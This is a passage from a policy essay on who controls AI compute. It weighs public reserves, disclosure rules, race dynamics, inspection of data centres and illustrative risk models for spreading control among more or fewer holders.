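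Such credits could provide far more compute than most public budgets. A 5% reserve at New Carlisle would be 35,000 H100-equivalents, almost 50% more than JUPITER has, and would be worth $1.75 billion at $50,000 each. If the same rule covered every new data centre in a large country, the public reserve would grow as fast as the industry, which ordinary public programmes have not done so far. This is the only instrument considered here that could noticeably change who decides how compute is used, though companies would still own the chips.

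Setting aside compute would also cost the companies more than the comparison with cable suggests, because cable companies often had spare channels, while every hour of compute has a paying customer during a shortage. A single town that asked for 5% might lose the data centre to a neighbouring town, so a national or regional rule would work better. Users would also need money for engineers and software, or large universities would take most of the credits. The right to the credits should be part of the planning permission or a binding contract, so that it survives a sale of the site.

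Her disclosure proposal would cost much less. Companies would report how much compute they control, who receives it (including their own laboratories) and on what price terms. A regulator could then work out each company's uncommitted capacity, which is the missing measure of concentrated control. Publishing every price might help rivals keep prices high, so companies could send the details confidentially to a regulator that published only totals. A small state negotiating a lease would then at least know whether a company claiming to have no spare chips was telling the truth.

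## When reducing concentration would do harm

Spreading control over compute can leave people worse off. If more companies and states could build the most capable AI, more of them could misuse it, and governments would find it harder to slow them all down. *AI centralization and the one ring*, an essay mostly about the dangers of a single dominant AI project, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

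### Misuse and theft

Advanced AI could help someone make a biological weapon. 80,000 Hours, which ranks extreme concentration of power among the world's most pressing problems, accepts that such misuse would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities.

Theft adds to the problem, because a thief needs to break into only one developer. Suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 10% chance of stealing a model from any given developer. With five developers, their chance of getting at least one model is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) agrees that one project would have fewer systems to protect and could use government security. But a single project would be a more tempting target, so foreign governments might attack it harder and sooner. Governments could instead require several developers to have strong security,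 or provide it for them.

The danger of spreading compute depends on how much each new holder gets. A university with 1,000 H100s would need about 19 months at peak speed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. It could run a powerful open-weight model, but so could anyone who rents chips. Giving 400 universities 1,000 chips each therefore adds fairly little danger, but giving twenty governments the means to train frontier models could add a lot.

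### Caution in a race

In most economic models of AI races, developers are less cautious when there are more competitors. In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates, developers cut safety to improve their chances of winning, which pushes their rivals to do the same. The winner's level of safety then determines the chance of disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds that a larger group of developers is more likely to include an unsafe one, who would then win the race.

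*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each laboratory gains from finishing early but bears only part of the risk that its speed creates.

| Case | Compute spent on making AI more capable | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
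|---|---|---|---|
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing laboratory accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk over the period, by at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

Here *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. For three laboratories, the formula gives 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5, or 8.25%. Under a rule that binds them all, a month's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by just 0.25%, because no laboratory falls behind a rival.

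Gan takes the 75% figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and doesn't present it as an estimate. If racing carried a 25% risk instead, a common rule would reduce the risk to about 4%. Gan also assumes that each additional laboratory has its own compute, so the model doesn't cover dividing an existing stock.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) finds that when a fixed stock of resources is divided among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. When there are few firms, giving each more resources can make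 AI safer, because they can spend more on safety as well as speed. She suggests that governments could limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of dispersal.

The best reply, based on Gan's own figures, is that a common rule reduces the risk of catastrophe far more than having fewer competitors or relying on one laboratory's restraint. Going from three racing laboratories to two still leaves a 53% chance of catastrophe, while a common rule for all three reduces it to 6%. If only one of the three slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would slow only a little and the risk would still be 57%.

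Gan also finds that one kind of dispersal would stop the race. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. But in practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Forethought says competition can also improve safety when companies examine one another's systems or publish safety research to look responsible.

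A common rule is probably easier to agree on when there are few competitors. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that two profit-seeking firms can sometimes pause without government involvement when neither is ahead and their AI is not too far beyond what safety research can handle. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds only limited evidence on whether developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

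### Inspection

Any rule on speed or safety needs inspectors, who can do their job more easily when the chips are in a few large buildings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would have governments monitor every cluster larger than 16 H100s. It estimates that they could locate the large data centres within days or weeks. If the 16 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025 were in sites of 100,000 each, inspectors would have 160 places to visit, compared with 16,000 if each site held 1,000.

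*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could jointly monitor everything that enters or leaves a data centre and install cameras to check that nobody adds or removes chips. It rates monitoring the entrances as highly feasible within two years. Some other checks become difficult if a site mixes old chips with new ones, or AI chips with ordinary ones.

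Developers may also need large sites less than they used to. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) explains that newer training methods need less communication between chips, so one company can spread a training run over several data centres, or many volunteers can contribute chips to it. This makes training harder to detect and shut down. The paper also notes that training by many contributors could limit harmful concentrations of power.

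Inspection is a reason to have few sites, but not few owners. Fifty universities could share ownership of one large data centre. Concentrating ownership also wouldn't guarantee few sites, since one hyperscaler can own fifty buildings. The draft treaty would let companies keep their large data centres if they accepted monitoring.

### Efficiency and authoritarian rivals

Developing AI has high fixed costs. The Cairo Review puts the full cost of developing GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at more than $100 million. If twenty developers each spent $100 million on similar models, they would spend $2 billion in total to produce roughly what one of them could have produced alone. Sharp and colleagues warn that forcing companies to redistribute compute could take resources from large projects with substantial benefits for society.

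Forethought replies that economies of scale favour fewer projects, but not necessarily one. If the revenue from advanced AI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two developers can both make money, and competition between them may produce better ideas. Much of the saving from a large data centre comes from the building and its power supply, and that saving remains if several organisations share the machines.

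A more political argument is that reducing concentration could help authoritarian states catch up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and favours controls on chip exports to China, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes*. His company would benefit from a policy that protects leading American developers, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. The Cairo Review describes a related claim that a lead of a few years gives the United States a "cushion" in which to develop AI safely. Breaking up a leading developer could shrink this cushion. In Tadepalli's model of software progress, a developer that lost half its research compute would work at about 73% of its previous speed. It would therefore lose about three months of progress in a year, which is nearly as much as the best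 closed models' lead over open-weight ones.

This is a good argument against weakening every leading developer at once, but it doesn't rule out dispersal among democracies. If American companies gave a tenth of the world's compute to public bodies in Canada, Japan and Kenya, China's share would stay at about 10%. Concentration also might not preserve the lead. Forethought expects that if the United States merged its AI projects, China might do the same and try harder to steal American models. The Cairo Review adds that export controls encourage China to develop its own chips, and that governments can use powers gained in the name of security for other purposes.

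### The theory of the second best

Wiens's warning that moving closer to an ideal can make things worse relies on the theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster set out in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956). According to the theory, whether fixing one fault helps can depend on which other faults remain.

A polluting monopoly is a common example. Suppose a monopolist makes 100 tonnes of a chemical each year, while competing firms would make 200. The monopolist's lower output is bad for buyers, but it happens to limit pollution. Each extra tonne is worth $10 more to buyers than it costs to make, but does $15 of damage to people downstream. If the government can't control the pollution, breaking up the monopoly produces $1,000 of benefit and $1,500 of damage each year.

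In an AI race, the equivalent of pollution control is a common rule on speed and safety. Splitting a large developer into three may produce more racing if no such rule exists, but could be harmless or even useful if one does.

The theory also applies when the state would take over control from private companies. Suppose five companies own 71% of the compute in a country with weak courts and a president who ignores the legislature. If the government seizes their data centres, it removes power that no company would have in a just society, but it then holds the whole 71% itself. That share's contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would rise from about 1,160 to 71² = 5,041. The president would also no longer face any large independent company that could refuse an order.

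The state can gain control of compute without owning it. Suppose the government splits the five companies into fifty equal ones, each of which needs a new licence from the president's office every year. Each has 1.42% of the compute, so together they add only about 100 points to the index, the usual measure of concentration. Yet the president's office decides which of them keep their chips, and none is big enough to resist. Control is now more concentrated than before, even though the index has fallen.

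Proposals for a single project in a democracy face a milder version of this problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a public-private partnership of the United States and its allies. It acknowledges that the partnership could reduce perhaps four leading projects to one, and that Congress and the courts would need strong powers over that project. Forethought hasn't seen a convincing account of what would stop such a project from ignoring these checks once it had enormous power. Its best guess is that centralising Western AGI development would be harmful on balance, though it is very uncertain.

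The theory of the second best implies that reformers should find out which other condition is missing and, if possible, fix it before reducing concentration. It doesn't justify leaving everything alone, since the present arrangement isn't the best available one either. A country with weak courts should be wary of nationalising data centres, but it could still let an independent university own some chips. Where courts work well, a judge can order a company to sell data centres to several private buyers without giving the government control of them.

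### A small model of two risks

The arguments for and against dispersal can be combined in a simple model in which all the numbers are invented. Suppose each holder of frontier compute has an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the risk that someone uses compute to gain unchecked rule is 10% divided by the number of holders, *n*. The sum of the two risks is

(1 − 0.99ⁿ) + 0.10 ÷ *n*

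| Holders | Risk of disaster | Risk of unchecked rule | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 10.6% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.5% | 18.7% |

Three holders are best here. When the risks are small, the best number is roughly the square root of the ratio of the risk of unchecked rule under one holder to each holder's risk of disaster, which is √10, or about 3.2. If each holder's risk of disaster were only 0.1%, the best number would be about ten. But if a single holder had a 10% chance of causing a disaster and only a 1% chance of gaining unchecked rule, one holder would be best. Adding the risks also treats the two outcomes as equally bad, which many people would dispute.

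The result changes if holders check one another. Suppose every other holder has a 20% chance of noticing a coming disaster and stopping it. With n holders, each holder's risk of causing a disaster is then 1% × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹, and the total risk falls from about 2% with five holders to 0.3% with twenty. This is optimistic, since holders can't stop a disaster they don't see coming, and one might happen too quickly for anyone to respond.

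Holders' risks may not be independent either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that failures may become correlated when important institutions depend on shared models or infrastructure. If all holders use the same flawed model, and any failure would affect them all at once, the risk of disaster is 1% however many there are. But they are also worse at checking one another, because they are likely to miss the same flaw.

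Competition can also make each holder more likely to cause a disaster. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to release AI too early when their technologies are more closely related. If racing doubled each holder's risk from 1% to 2%, the chance that at least one of five holders causes a disaster would rise from 4.9% to 9.6%.

Dispersal is especially bad if it adds many small holders without reducing the largest holder's share. Suppose one company has 80% of the compute and twenty others have 1% each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 6,420, equivalent to about 1.6 equal holders. If the risk of unchecked rule depends on this effective number, it is about 6.4%, while the risk of disaster from 21 holders is 19%. The 19% figure is correct only if a holder with 1% is as dangerous as one with 80%, which is probably false for training frontier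 models but may be true for some kinds of misuse.

### Dispersing chips, access or authority

Rawls held that a step taken under non-ideal conditions should be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to work. These conditions can help in choosing between ways to disperse control. The philosopher A. John Simmons argues in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010) that a step works only if it helps a society reach full justice in the long run. A temporary setback may therefore pass this test, and an improvement may fail it by blocking greater improvements.

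A government could give more people their own chips, give them access to chips that others own, or give several bodies authority over chips that stay where they are.

| | Chips | Access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | More organisations own them | Owners must let others use some of them | Several bodies must approve major uses |
| Permissible? | Yes for new chips; seizing old ones needs strong reasons and compensation | Usually, with fair payment | If the bodies are accountable |
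| Politically possible? | Gradually, as companies build more | Often, through permits and contracts | Easier within one country than between rivals |
| Likely to work? | Good against domination; may add racers | Good for fair shares; weak against a seizure of power | Good against dangerous projects, if approval is really necessary |
| Longer path to justice | Creates holders who can resist | May deepen dependence if owners can withdraw it | Builds shared institutions; may also entrench present owners |

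Dispersing authority avoids many of the harms described above because it doesn't add competitors, duplicate data centres or create more places to inspect. For example, a developer that wanted to train a much more capable model might need approval from a regulator, an independent safety body and representatives of several allied countries. Forethought suggests that a central body could approve such training while several companies continued to compete. It also suggests a single project that only trains and tests models, then shares them with private companies that adapt them and sell access.

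Authority can also be divided between countries. In its work on AGI and world government, Forethought favours an explicitly temporary coalition of democracies with fixed voting shares. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls such a project the most desirable feasible option, but lists bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power as concerns.

The obvious weakness is that whoever has the chips may ignore everyone else. The small model can show how much this matters. Suppose one site carries a 1% risk of disaster, and five bodies share authority over it. If the arrangement holds, the risk of unchecked rule is 2%, as with five separate holders, and if it fails, the risk is 10%. With a probability *q* of failure, the total is

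1% + 10% × *q* + 2% × (1 − *q*)

This is lower than the 6.3% for three separate holders only if *q* is below about 41%. Shared authority is therefore worth more if the approving bodies can physically stop the machines than if they can only object. Digital keys like those Bostrom suggests could, for example, give them that power.

For the largest training runs, shared authority is probably the best first step, because extra competitors do the most harm there. Hospitals and most researchers mainly need secure access to compute. Independent public bodies should still get some chips, enough to be useful but too few to compete at the frontier, so that people have an alternative if shared authority fails.

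### Plans that backfire, and when to wait

80,000 Hours warns that badly executed plans against concentrated power could backfire. They could provoke opposition from people who expect to gain from concentration, or show those people how a small group might take control. They could also start a scramble in which people seize power because they expect others to do so first. If a government announced a limit on compute holdings two years in advance, companies might buy as many chips as they could before it took effect. For now, 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the danger in mind rather than work on it directly. It thinks measures that power-seekers would find hard to misuse, such as transparency rules and audits, are less likely to backfire.

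Sharp and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, people know too little about a technology to regulate it well, but by the time they know enough, it may be too entrenched to change. Uncertainty can therefore be a reason either to wait or to act quickly.

Delay makes most sense when a mistake would be hard to undo and waiting would provide useful information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan is worth 10 if it works and −10 if it backfires. A year of study would show which, but there is a 20% chance that the opportunity disappears during that year. If *p* is the probability that the plan works, a government should act now only if

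10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 0.8 × 10*p*

which means that *p* must be above about 83%. If the government could quickly reverse the plan, so that backfiring cost only 1, it should act whenever *p* is above about 33%. And if the year of study would teach it nothing, a plan worth doing at all is worth doing now.

On this reasoning, a government may fairly postpone nationalising or breaking up large developers while it studies the effects. It has much less excuse for delaying a disclosure rule or a trial right of access, because either could be repealed and would produce some of the missing information. A hyperscaler has even less excuse for arguing that too little is known to regulate it if it refuses to reveal how much spare capacity it has.
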